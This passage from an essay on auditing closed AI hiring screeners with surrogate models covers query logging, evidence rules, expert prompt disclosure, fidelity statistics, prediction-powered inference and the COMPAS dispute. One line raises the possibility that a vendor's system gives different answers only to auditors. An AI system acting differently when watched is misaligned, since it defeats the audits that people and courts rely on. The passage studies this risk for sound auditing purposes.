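- the exact input and the complete output, including errors and refusals;
- the time, the account and the settings;
- any version name or other identifier that came back with the answer;
- the reason for sending it, such as a pilot test or part of the main sample.

Pilot tests and failed ideas belong in the log because they affect how much the successful tests prove. Suppose the screener treats the groups identically and the expert tries 40 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck. On average, two will show one. If the expert reports those two and omits the other 38, the report will look like convincing evidence of a difference that doesn't exist. The simplest protection against this is to write down the main comparison before sending any queries.

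### Checking which version answered

A company can change the model behind an interface without changing the interface's name. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested for such changes by comparing an interface's answers with a trusted copy's answers to the same prompts, using a statistical measure of how far apart two collections of text are. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, one such test detected alterations to the model a median of 77.4% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

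The applicant's expert has no trusted copy of the screener, but can check for updates by comparing the screener's answers over time. For example, the expert could send the same 500 varied applications every week. If the screener always gives the same answer to the same application, a single changed answer reveals an update. An update that altered 1% of answers would have a 99% chance of changing at least one of the 500, but one that altered 0.1% would go undetected about 60% of the time.

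If the answers are partly random, the expert first has to measure how much they vary between runs when nothing has changed. Suppose two runs on the same day disagree on 20 of the 500 applications. If next month's run disagrees with the first on 60, something has almost certainly changed. If it disagrees on 22, there may have been no change, but there could also have been a small one, or one that affects only kinds of application missing from the 500.

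### Authentication and retired versions

The applicant also has to authenticate the log. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, whoever offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim it is. This standard is lower than Rule 702's because the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. One way to authenticate the output of a process under Rule 901 is to describe the process and show that it produces an accurate result. The expert could explain how the logging software worked and show that it saved answers unaltered.

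The expert can deposit a hash of each day's log with someone independent. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does, so the vendor will struggle to argue that anybody edited the log afterwards. A hash can't show that the answers came from the screener, let alone from the March version. For that, the expert needs saved confirmation messages and version identifiers, or the vendor's own records of the same queries.

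The applicant has a bigger problem if the vendor no longer has the March version. A party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant evidence, so the applicant's lawyer should write early and ask the vendor to keep the old weights, settings and surrounding software, naming each one. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can order measures to repair the damage if a party loses irreplaceable electronic information that it should have kept. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information before telling the jury to presume that it was unfavourable. A vendor that deleted the March version in a routine update, before anyone complained, has probably broken no duty.

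In a copyright example from Cen and colleagues, a publisher wants to query models released before and after one of its articles appeared. If only the later models can reproduce the article, the developer can hardly argue that those models are just predicting ordinary journalistic phrases. The developer replies that it has retired the older models and offers searches of its training data instead. Under the proposed test, the judge should accept that offer only if the searches would serve the publisher's purpose equally well. In the applicant's case, the best substitute for the March version might be answers recorded before June, or a surrogate trained on them.

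In the *New York Times*'s case against Microsoft and OpenAI, evidence disappeared while the parties were arguing about access. OpenAI let the publishers search its training data only on two virtual machines that it controlled. In November 2024, after the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and search results vanished from one of the machines. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed mishandling of the machines. The recovered files had lost their names and folder structure, so the publishers could not use them to show where the articles had gone. An expert who has to work on the vendor's computers should ask for the right to copy the log off them every day.

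The parties had a separate dispute over users' conversations. OpenAI had not preserved its output logs since the complaint, and in May 2025 the court ordered it to start, even for chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost in June. The court ended the general order in September, keeping it only for accounts linked to certain domains, and in December ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized logs. Conversations that OpenAI deleted before May 2025 may be lost.

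Companies now have another reason to keep such records. In a memo on December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memo mentions "zero data retention", an arrangement in which a model's provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. The memo creates no new duty to keep records, but private plaintiffs can ask for whatever records companies choose to keep.

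### Handing over the log

The expert's own records are open to discovery too. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, an environmental group is suing over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, and a research assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find potentially relevant documents among those the defendants had produced, and Shell asked for the prompts.

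On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the group to disclose the prompts. He wrote that an expert's methodology "is fair ground for discovery" and that narrowing down the documents was part of that methodology, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026). The article describes the order as apparently the first of its kind in a federal court. The parties had agreed to exempt the experts' "notes, drafts, or communications", but Farrish found that the agreement did not clearly cover prompts.

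The group objected, and District Judge Vernon Oliver affirmed the order in November 2026. He added, as a second reason, that prompts used to choose what an expert reads are part of "the basis" for her opinions, which Rule 26 requires her report to disclose. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) gives December 18 as the deadline for compliance. Compliance may be difficult because the assistant had not kept a complete log of prompts and outputs, as The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026) notes. The May order did not decide whether Oreskes may testify or whether lawyers' own prompts are privileged.

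One trial court's ruling doesn't bind others, but the argument for disclosure is stronger for a surrogate. Oreskes's prompts only helped her choose what to read, whereas the expert builds the surrogate from the queries to the screener and its answers. Rule 26 requires an expert's report to include the facts or data that the witness "considered", a word broad enough to cover queries that the expert looked at and decided not to use.

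Opponents want these records because they can be damaging. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) describes ChatGPT prompts that revealed how an expert had produced a report defending 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over a fatal explosion. The title appears to quote one of the prompts. The applicant's expert would be similarly hurt by a log full of queries designed to make the screener look bad, with none that looked for innocent explanations.

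The applicant's lawyer might try to avoid this by running the early queries personally. Courts are more likely to protect prompts that a lawyer wrote, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). But if the lawyer sent 30,000 applications and gave the expert the 10,000 most useful answers, the expert would have a biased sample and no way to measure the bias. It's better for the expert to send all the queries the surrogate depends on.

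Disclosure also has to come on time and in the right form. Christian Sandvig, a plaintiff in *Sandvig v. Barr*, was later due to testify as an expert for people suing over Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud. According to Cen and colleagues, the plaintiffs had designated Sandvig only to rebut the other side's witnesses and had not served the full expert report required for testimony on their main case. The judge barred the testimony without deciding whether Sandvig was right about the system.

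## Building the surrogate and measuring its error

Once the log is in order, ordinary software can fit a surrogate to 9,000 recorded answers in minutes. Measuring how often the surrogate is wrong, and working out how those errors affect a claim about groups A and B, is harder.

The procedure resembles the one that Le Merrer and colleagues describe, but adds held-out queries to measure the error:

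1. Draw inputs at random from the population the claim is about.
2. Send them to the closed system and record its answers.
3. Split the record at random into training queries and held-out queries.
4. Fit the surrogate to the training queries.
5. Run the surrogate on the held-out queries and compare its answers with the recorded ones.
6. If there is budget left, find inputs on which the surrogate is unsure, query the system on those, add the answers to the training queries and go back to step 4.

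The inputs should be ones that could occur in practice. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) varied US census records with two kinds of random noise. About 73% of the resulting records broke physical limits, for example by showing negative capital gains or more than 168 working hours in a week. Much of what a surrogate learned from applications like these would be how the screener handles impossible inputs. It's safer to edit real applications.

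If the log contains pairs of near-identical queries, the split in step 3 should keep both versions of each pair on the same side. If one is used for training and the other is held out, the measured error will be too low, because the surrogate was trained on almost the same query. If the expert trains thirty surrogates and picks the one that does best on the held-out queries, part of its lead will be luck, so its error should be measured on a third set of queries, used only once at the end.

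Some screeners return the score behind each decision, and a surrogate can learn more from scores than from decisions alone. An application that scores 51% and one that scores 99% both come back as "advance", but only the first was nearly rejected.

### Three measures of fidelity

For answers that fall into categories, such as "advance" and "reject", the natural measure of error is the disagreement rate. The applicant's surrogate disagreed with the original system on 5% of a sample of 1,000 held-out queries, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3.8% and 6.5%.

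For numerical scores there are two common measures. Write f(x) for the system's score on input x, g(x) for the surrogate's score, and m for the number of held-out queries. The root mean squared error, or RMSE, is

RMSE = √[ (1/m) × Σ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² ]

It is in the same units as the score and gives large misses extra weight. R-squared compares the surrogate's squared errors with those of a lazy rival that predicts the system's average score, f̄, for everybody:

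R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

R² is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a baseline that always predicts the mean score, and negative for a surrogate that does worse than that baseline. Neither R² nor RMSE means much alone, because R² also depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose the screener's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the surrogate's RMSE is 5. Then R² is 1 − 25/400, or 0.94. If the expert tested the same surrogate only on very similar applicants, whose scores had a standard deviation of 6, the same RMSE would give an R² of 0.31.

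The disagreement rate includes no comparison with a trivial model, so the expert should add one. If the screener advanced only 5% of applicants, a surrogate that rejected everyone would have 95% fidelity and would be useless. Burger proposes reporting skill, which is the surrogate's improvement over a stated reference model, alongside the raw error.

All of these measures are averages, which can hide large errors in particular regions. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points, picked 50 points where its output barely favored either class, and fitted a simple surrogate to the network's outputs in the area around each one. The mean squared disagreement was 0.054 over the whole area but 0.109 close to the chosen point, and skill relative to a constant prediction fell from 0.74 to 0.26. This matters to the rejected applicant, particularly if they narrowly missed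 out. A surrogate that is right about 95% of all applications may do far worse on applications like theirs, so the expert should report the error for those separately.

### Surrogates without queries

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), the best-known early use of surrogates for auditing, used existing datasets instead of querying the closed systems. Each dataset recorded people's characteristics, the scores a closed system had given them and what later happened to them. The study trained two models on each dataset, a "mimic" model to predict the system's score and an "outcome" model to predict the real outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Both were of the same transparent type, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so anyone can plot the contributions and subtract one model's from the other's. If age raises the score in the mimic model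 more than it raises the risk in the outcome model, the closed system may be overestimating older people's risk.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on systems they knew something about. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave zero to everything else. Another was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data had 16 features, and the police said they used eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and practically none to the others.

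It did much worse on COMPAS, a proprietary score for a defendant's risk of reoffending and the subject of a long dispute about racial bias. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and no mimic model, whether simple linear or complex, had an RMSE below 2. Adding 3,000 people to the training data lowered the RMSE only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used information missing from the data, and they devised a test for this. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic and outcome models should tend to make errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and about zero for the other three systems. The COMPAS correlation is weak, but it is consistent with the failure of every kind of mimic model.

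The applicant's expert is better placed, because someone who writes the whole application knows what is in it. But the screener might also use information outside the application, such as how long the applicant took to fill in the form. In that case, adding more queries would eventually stop reducing the surrogate's error.

### A blinded test with planted flaws

A low average error doesn't guarantee that a particular finding from a surrogate is correct. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested both average error and the correctness of particular findings, using models in which they had planted known faults.

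They trained eight models of four kinds, from logistic regression to neural networks, on data from a large stroke trial to predict either death or "death or dependency" within six months. They then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models, 24 of them flawed. The first copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, the second reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an abrupt step in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

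OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could only run code that returned the audited model's predictions. It had to write a surrogate formula and list the model's problems, both in a form a program could check. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging before the first run.

The language model's surrogates were very faithful, with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a conventional surrogate that an analyst might fit. But their formulas were much longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42, which would matter to an expert who had to explain one to a jury. For two of the neural networks, Liu and Yang also let the auditor load the weights, which raised the mean R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

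The auditor, a language model, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so we count this as 23 flaws out of 24, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. A script written for the task found all 24, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for. The auditor also had some help, since its instructions named the three kinds of flaw.

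But the auditor reported a great many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 reports, and 655 of them (60%) failed the check they had set in advance. They had expected at most 10%. For steps and subgroups, the check required a difference of at least 0.25 in the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A change of 0.25 takes a 50% risk to about 56%. When they looked at the failures afterwards, as shares of all the checkable reports, they found that:

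- 412 (38%) described something that was there but too small to pass. Nearly all were steps in models that are built out of steps, with a median size of 0.15.
- 79 (7%) were true for at least 5% of patients but not on average.
- 164 (15%) described something they could not find in the model.

Most of the failed reports were trivial or local rather than invented. The 60% depends heavily on Liu and Yang's threshold, and they chose the categories used to discount it after seeing the results. The first category also has no minimum size, so it could include effects too small for any doctor to care about. The 15% is more worrying for a court, because about one checkable report in seven had no basis that the checks could detect.

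The high R² doesn't contradict this. R² measures the fit of the whole surrogate over all patients, while each report is a claim about one feature or one kind of patient. The ranking of the reports was useful when the model had a planted flaw, which came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But someone auditing a real system doesn't know whether it has a flaw, and the auditor also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. In 11 of those, the first problem listed did not exist.

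This is a good reason to confirm a surrogate's findings on the system itself, as Le Merrer and colleagues advise, and to write down beforehand how large an effect has to be to count.

Liu and Yang also tested whether unexpected relationships in the clean models held among real patients. Of the 601 relationships the auditor listed, 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. The auditor could therefore describe a model accurately and still report noise that the model had learned, which is not a defect when the claim is about how the screener behaves.

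### Choosing queries where surrogates differ

Step 6 of the procedure promises to save queries, which matters if the vendor limits them. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, built a method called BAFA that trains two surrogates instead of one:

1. Query a small starting sample.
2. Train two surrogates that both come within a fixed tolerance of every recorded score. Train one to make the gap between two groups as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible.
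3. Take the two gaps as the ends of an interval and the midpoint as the estimate.
4. Query the inputs on which the two surrogates differ most, and repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

The gap here is a difference in AUC, the probability that a system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In a test for hate speech, AUC is the probability that the system scores a random hateful comment above a random harmless one.

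Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a hate speech classifier that they had deliberately biased and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked to guess people's occupations from short biographies. To bring the average error below 0.02, BAFA needed 144 queries for hate speech and 340 for the biographies. Ordinary sampling, balanced by group, needed 5,956 and 1,748. A second version of BAFA, with a different rule for choosing queries, needed 256 and 356.

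These are big savings, but the biography result is less impressive because the true gap there was only about 0.02 to 0.045. An auditor who guessed 0.03 without sending any queries would also have been within 0.02. The intervals contained the true gap at least 95% of the time for hate speech but only 33% to 37% of the time for the biographies, probably because the surrogates were small models quite unlike GPT-4.1-mini. The biography intervals usually missed by only about 0.01, but an expert could not honestly call them 95% intervals. In a real audit the auditor doesn't know the true gap, so they can't tell when the error drops below 0.02 and have to rely on the intervals.

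AUC is also the wrong measure for the applicant. The expert can't compute it without knowing which applicants would have been good at the job. A screener could also rank good applicants above bad ones equally well within each group and still advance far more of group A.

### What 95% fidelity leaves open

The applicant cares about the difference in selection rates between the two groups. Suppose all 10,000 applications were random draws from a large pool of realistic ones, with 5,000 from each group. The expert trains the surrogate on 8,000 of them and holds out 1,000 from each group. The surrogate disagrees with the screener on 5% of the held-out applications in each group. The expert then runs the surrogate on a million more applications from the pool, half from each group. It advances 40% of group A and 34% of group B.

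That is a gap of 6 percentage points, measured on the surrogate rather than the closed system. It also measures something different from the 4-point gap in the earlier paired test, because the applications now differ in more than the details that suggest an applicant's group.

To see how far the screener's gap could be from 6 points, start with group A. The two models can disagree in two ways, so

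screener's rate = surrogate's rate + share that only the screener advances − share that only the surrogate advances

The two shares on the right add up to the disagreement rate, 5%. The screener's rate for group A therefore can't be more than 5 points away from 40%, and lies between 35% and 45%. By the same argument, its rate for group B lies between 29% and 39%. Subtracting one from the other gives the bound:

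screener's gap = surrogate's gap ± (disagreement rate for A + disagreement rate for B) = 6 ± (5 + 5)

The true gap could be anywhere from −4 to 16 points. At −4, the screener advances 35% of group A and 39% of group B, which is discrimination in the opposite direction. So the surrogate, despite its 95% fidelity, does not show which group the screener favours. The fidelity figures alone could settle that only if the two disagreement rates added up to less than 6 points. Each 5% disagreement rate is also an estimate, and the true rate could be 6.5%, so a careful expert would widen the range to −7 to 19 points.

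Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, prove a version of this bound for cases where only the overall disagreement rate is known. The error in the gap is then at most that rate divided by the smaller group's share of the population. With equal groups, this is 5% divided by 0.5, the same 10 points. If group B made up only a tenth of applicants, it would be 50 points, because all the mismatches could be in group B. An expert who reports only a single fidelity figure for everyone therefore leaves out the most important information, which is the fidelity within each group.

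The bound assumes the worst about the mismatches. It is the right tool for a reader who has only the fidelity figures, but the expert also has the screener's 2,000 held-out answers and can simply count them. Suppose the screener advanced 400 of the 1,000 in group A and 340 of the 1,000 in group B. The usual 95% interval for the difference is

6 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000) = 6 ± 4.2 points

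The 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 10.2 points, so the screener favours group A. (A method for computing 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies.) The expert needed those 2,000 answers anyway to compute the surrogate's fidelity, and the answers alone are stronger evidence than the surrogate and its fidelity figure combined.

For this kind of claim, more queries also reduce error more than access to the system's internals does. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps in selection rates between two groups, then trained neural networks to estimate those gaps from between 4 and 100 queries. With a reasonably large network, raising the number of queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while revealing the classifiers' internal layers cut it by only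 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a gap in selection rates is the difference between two averages of outputs, so it can be calculated from outputs alone.

### Correcting the surrogate

The expert can do better than either method by combining them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use a small number of real measurements to correct a model's predictions on a much larger sample. For one group, with n held-out queries and N applications in the large pool, the corrected rate is

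corrected rate = (1/N) × Σ g(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) × Σ [g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)]

Here g and f are 1 for "advance" and 0 for "reject". The first sum runs over the pool, where only the surrogate has answered. The second runs over the held-out queries, where both have, and it measures how much the surrogate overstates the rate on average. The 95% interval is

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √( s²₍g−f₎ / n + s²₍g₎ / N )

where s²₍g−f₎ is the variance of the surrogate's errors and s²₍g₎ is the variance of its answers. With half a million applications per group, the second term almost vanishes. The first is small because the surrogate is usually right. On 95% of applications the error is zero, so its variance is about 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the screener's own answers in group A.

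For the gap, the expert does this for each group, subtracts the rates and adds the variances:

1.96 × √(0.05 / 1,000 + 0.05 / 1,000) = 2.0 points

The interval is now less than half as wide as the one from counting alone. Where its centre falls depends on whether the mismatches cancel out. Each group has 50 of them, and the table shows three ways they could divide:

| Group A: only surrogate advances / only screener advances | Group B: only surrogate advances / only screener advances | Corrected gap |
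|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 6 ± 2.0 points |
| 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 0 ± 2.0 points |
| 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 | −4 ± 1.9 points |

The surrogate has 95% fidelity and shows a 6-point gap in every row. If the mismatches cancel within each group, the corrected gap is 4 to 8 points and the screener clearly favours group A. In the second row, there is no sign of a gap after correction. The expert can use the held-out queries to check whether the mismatches cancel, rather than assume that they do.

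The method does need some other assumptions. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three:

- The queried and unqueried applications come from the same population. If the held-out queries were all for warehouse jobs, they couldn't correct the surrogate's answers about drivers.
- The surrogate was trained on data that do not overlap with the queries used to correct it.
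- Every input that the surrogate needs is available for every application.

For a closed system, a fourth is that the same version of the screener gave all the answers used in the correction.

The second assumption is easy to break by accident. A surrogate fits its training queries unusually well, so an expert who uses them for the correction will underestimate its errors. Song and colleagues show on housing data that this makes the intervals too narrow. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulated setting in which intervals contained the true value about 87% of the time instead of 95% when training and correction were not kept apart and the variance was not adjusted to compensate. Keeping them apart or adjusting the variance brought the figure back to nearly 95%.

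Choosing queries where the surrogate is unsure breaks the first assumption, because the queries are no longer a random sample. Suppose 20% of applications are borderline, and the surrogate gets 17% of those wrong and 2% of the rest wrong. Its overall disagreement rate is then 5%. If the expert uses half the queries on borderline applications, the raw disagreement rate in the log will be 9.5%.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, solve this with weights. The expert gives each application a known probability of selection, higher where the surrogate's prediction is less certain, and divides each observed error by that probability. An application with a 1-in-50 chance of selection then counts as 50 applications, and the estimate is right on average. In their experiments, the reduction in measurements compared with a conventional sample reached 80% or more. The method works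 only if the surrogate's uncertainty predicts its errors well. Otherwise, a few errors in predictions rated as near certain get very large weights, and *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* warns that the estimates can become noisy and the intervals wide.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that plain prediction-powered inference is the special case of active inference in which every application has the same chance of selection. An expert who distrusts the surrogate's uncertainty estimates can use this plain version instead.

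The vendor's lawyer could also reasonably ask why the expert trained a surrogate at all. The correction used 2,000 queries, and training used another 8,000. If the expert had instead counted the screener's answers to all 10,000, the interval would have been 6 ± 1.9 points, slightly narrower than the corrected one and much easier to explain.

*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to use the same set of measurements both to train a model and to correct it. The expert could divide the 10,000 queries into ten parts and train ten surrogates, each on nine of the parts, then correct each surrogate with the part left out of its training. Every query would then contribute to the correction. If the disagreement rate stayed at 5%, the interval would shrink to roughly ± 0.9 points.

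A poor surrogate narrows the interval much less. The rough surrogate from the discovery dispute had a 15% disagreement rate. With 1,000 held-out queries per group, its corrected interval would be about ± 3.4 points, compared with ± 4.2 from counting. If the disagreement rate were above about 23%, the plain correction would give a wider interval than counting. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting how much weight the predictions get in the estimate, down to zero if they are bad enough.

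## When a close match still supports the wrong conclusion

Held-out queries can correct a surrogate's average error, but the applicant may need to prove something other than an average, such as which factor the screener uses or why it rejected one person. A surrogate that closely matches the recorded answers can still be wrong about both. It can also be wrong about applicants unlike those the expert tested, or copy answers that the vendor gives only to auditors.

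### Different rules, same answers

Suppose groups A and B are ethnic groups in a segregated city. The expert copied addresses from real applicants, so every group A application in the log has a northern ZIP code and every group B application has a southern one. The expert trains two surrogates that both give one point per year of experience and advance anyone with at least five points. One adds two points for a northern ZIP code, and the other adds two points for a name that suggests group A.

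The two surrogates give the same answer to every application in the log. If one disagrees with the screener on 50 of the 1,000 held-out queries, the other disagrees on the same 50. Both have 95% fidelity, and another 10,000 queries of the same kind would not show which is closer to the truth. They differ only on combinations missing from the log, such as the last two rows here, for applicants with four years' experience:

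| Name suggests | ZIP code | ZIP code surrogate | Ethnicity surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | North | Advances | Advances |
| Group B | South | Rejects | Rejects |
| Group A | South | Rejects | Advances |
| Group B | North | Advances | Rejects |

To find out which is right, the expert has to write applications that aren't in the log. They could send the screener 200 pairs that differ only in ZIP code and another 200 that differ only in name. Every applicant should have three or four years' experience, because under either rule the extra two points change the answer only at that level. If changing the ZIP code alters the answer in 170 pairs and changing the name alters it in 2, the ethnicity surrogate is wrong, despite its 95% fidelity. If both changes alter many answers, the screener probably uses both. If neither does, both surrogates are wrong, and the screener may be using something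 else that differs between the neighbourhoods, such as the applicant's school.

Whether an AI system penalises ethnicity directly or penalises a ZIP code correlated with it can matter a good deal in court, because the two may give rise to separate legal claims with different defences.

Sometimes the expert can't vary one factor alone. The form might reject a street address that doesn't match its ZIP code. The screener might look people up in an outside database, where an invented applicant has no record. A name can suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity, so the expert should use many different names for each group. And if the vendor has blocked the expert's access, the expert has only old records to work with.

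### The COMPAS dispute

Outsiders studying COMPAS, the proprietary risk score that Tan and colleagues found hard to imitate, were in that last position. They had records of people COMPAS had already scored. Race was correlated with age and criminal history in those records, and they couldn't resubmit a record with only the race changed.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression that ProPublica's reporters fitted to the records of 6,172 defendants. The regression predicted whether a defendant got a medium or high score rather than a low one, using race, sex, number of prior offences, type of charge and age band (under 25, 25 to 45 or over 45). It was much like a surrogate, except that it also used whether the defendant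 later reoffended, which COMPAS could not have known.

ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score. The published coefficients give this figure for a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who was charged with a felony and didn't reoffend. The regression gives him an 18% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and a 26% chance if he is black. The ratio is different for other kinds of defendant. A similar regression for the violent-crime score gave a figure of 77%. In its main story, ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

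The reporters also counted errors, which does not require a model of COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants received a low score.

The developer, Northpointe (now equivant), rejected the analysis, arguing in part that ProPublica had compared the wrong kind of error. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that Northpointe was describing predictive values, meaning how often a label turns out to be right, while ProPublica had reported false and true positive rates. The two races look similar on predictive values, because 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher scores went on to reoffend. Both sets of figures are correct and come from the same records. A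 better surrogate would not settle this part of the dispute, which is about which kind of fairness matters.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued instead that ProPublica's regression assumed the wrong form for the effect of age. If COMPAS scores fall steadily with age, a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old should get quite different scores, but the regression treats them alike. If black defendants in that age range tend to be younger, the regression will attribute some of the effect of their age to their race.

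To support this, they reconstructed part of COMPAS:

1. They started from the developer's guide, which gives the score as a sum of separate parts for age, age at first arrest, criminal history and other subjects. Being older lowers the score, and so does a later first arrest. Nothing else should lower it.
2. At any given age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone with a first arrest at that age and no other risk factors.
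3. They plotted scores against age and traced the bottom edge of the plot, using 100 people with no known risk factors. If the assumptions hold, this edge is the part of the score that depends on age.
4. They subtracted it from everyone's score and tried to predict what was left.

The edge falls by 0.056 raw-score points a year until about age 33, 0.033 until about 50 and 0.021 after that. (COMPAS converts the raw score to a number from 1 to 10.) Between 25 and 45, age alone lowers the raw score by nearly 0.9 points. The models that Rudin and colleagues fitted to the remainder had a typical error of only about 0.5 points, so ProPublica ignored a large difference by putting everyone from 25 to 45 in its middle band.

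Rudin and colleagues next predicted the remainder with and without race, using four kinds of model for each of two scores. Adding race reduced the error by only 0.008 to 0.015 points. They hypothesise from this that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

Rudin and colleagues' criticism of ProPublica is better supported than their own hypothesis. A regression with the wrong age curve can't isolate the effect of race, so ProPublica claimed too much. But adding race reduced the error in all eight comparisons. And if other inputs are closely correlated with race, leaving race out reduces accuracy only slightly even when the closed system uses it, just as the ZIP code surrogate would lose no accuracy by ignoring names. Rudin and colleagues also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and could not explain most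 of the remainder. They acknowledge that only the developer could verify their hypotheses.

Northpointe replied in 2020 that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners, not a technical one. Rudin and colleagues answered in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020): "It is an equation!" Their answer seems fair, but Northpointe made a better point about the data. COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the link between the score and criminal history became somewhat clearer, which casts doubt on their earlier finding that it was weak.

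Several outsiders also wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, which is the length of its questionnaire. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the great majority of those items play no part in the risk score, and Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26. In a preprint, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrongly wrote that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published article, which has the same title, corrected this to three age bands. That error was easy to check because ProPublica had released its data and code.

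A more cautious way to report this kind of evidence is to give a range. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici consider every model in a broad class that predicts COMPAS scores fairly accurately, and report the least and the most that any of them relies on race and sex. The range contains COMPAS's reliance if at least one of those models relies on these factors as much as COMPAS does. For the segregated city, the range for ethnicity would run from zero to two points, because the log can't narrow it further.

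The models in the range must imitate the closed system's output. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) calls ProPublica's conclusion about COMPAS unwarranted and reports good models for the same county that don't rely on race. But those models predict who reoffends, not what score COMPAS gives, so they are little help in understanding how COMPAS behaves.

### New applicants and new versions

A surrogate's disagreement rate applies to the kind of application the expert tested. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove a general limit on how fast such a guarantee weakens. They study surrogates that pick out promising candidates, such as new materials or neural network designs. Their work applies to the screener only by analogy, but the same arithmetic applies.

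Their guarantee covers one fixed surrogate and one distribution of inputs. Retraining the surrogate voids it. If the inputs change, the possible failure rate rises with the size of the change, β, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of inputs. For one application drawn at random, the limit is

new disagreement rate ≤ old disagreement rate + β

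Suppose 90% of the expert's queries were for warehouse jobs and 10% for driving jobs, but the employer's applications are now 70% warehouse and 30% driving. If nothing else about the applications changed, β is 0.2, and a 5% disagreement rate could rise to as much as 25%. The actual rise is usually smaller. If the surrogate disagrees with the closed system on 4% of warehouse applications and 14% of driving applications, its overall disagreement rate rises from 5% to 7%.

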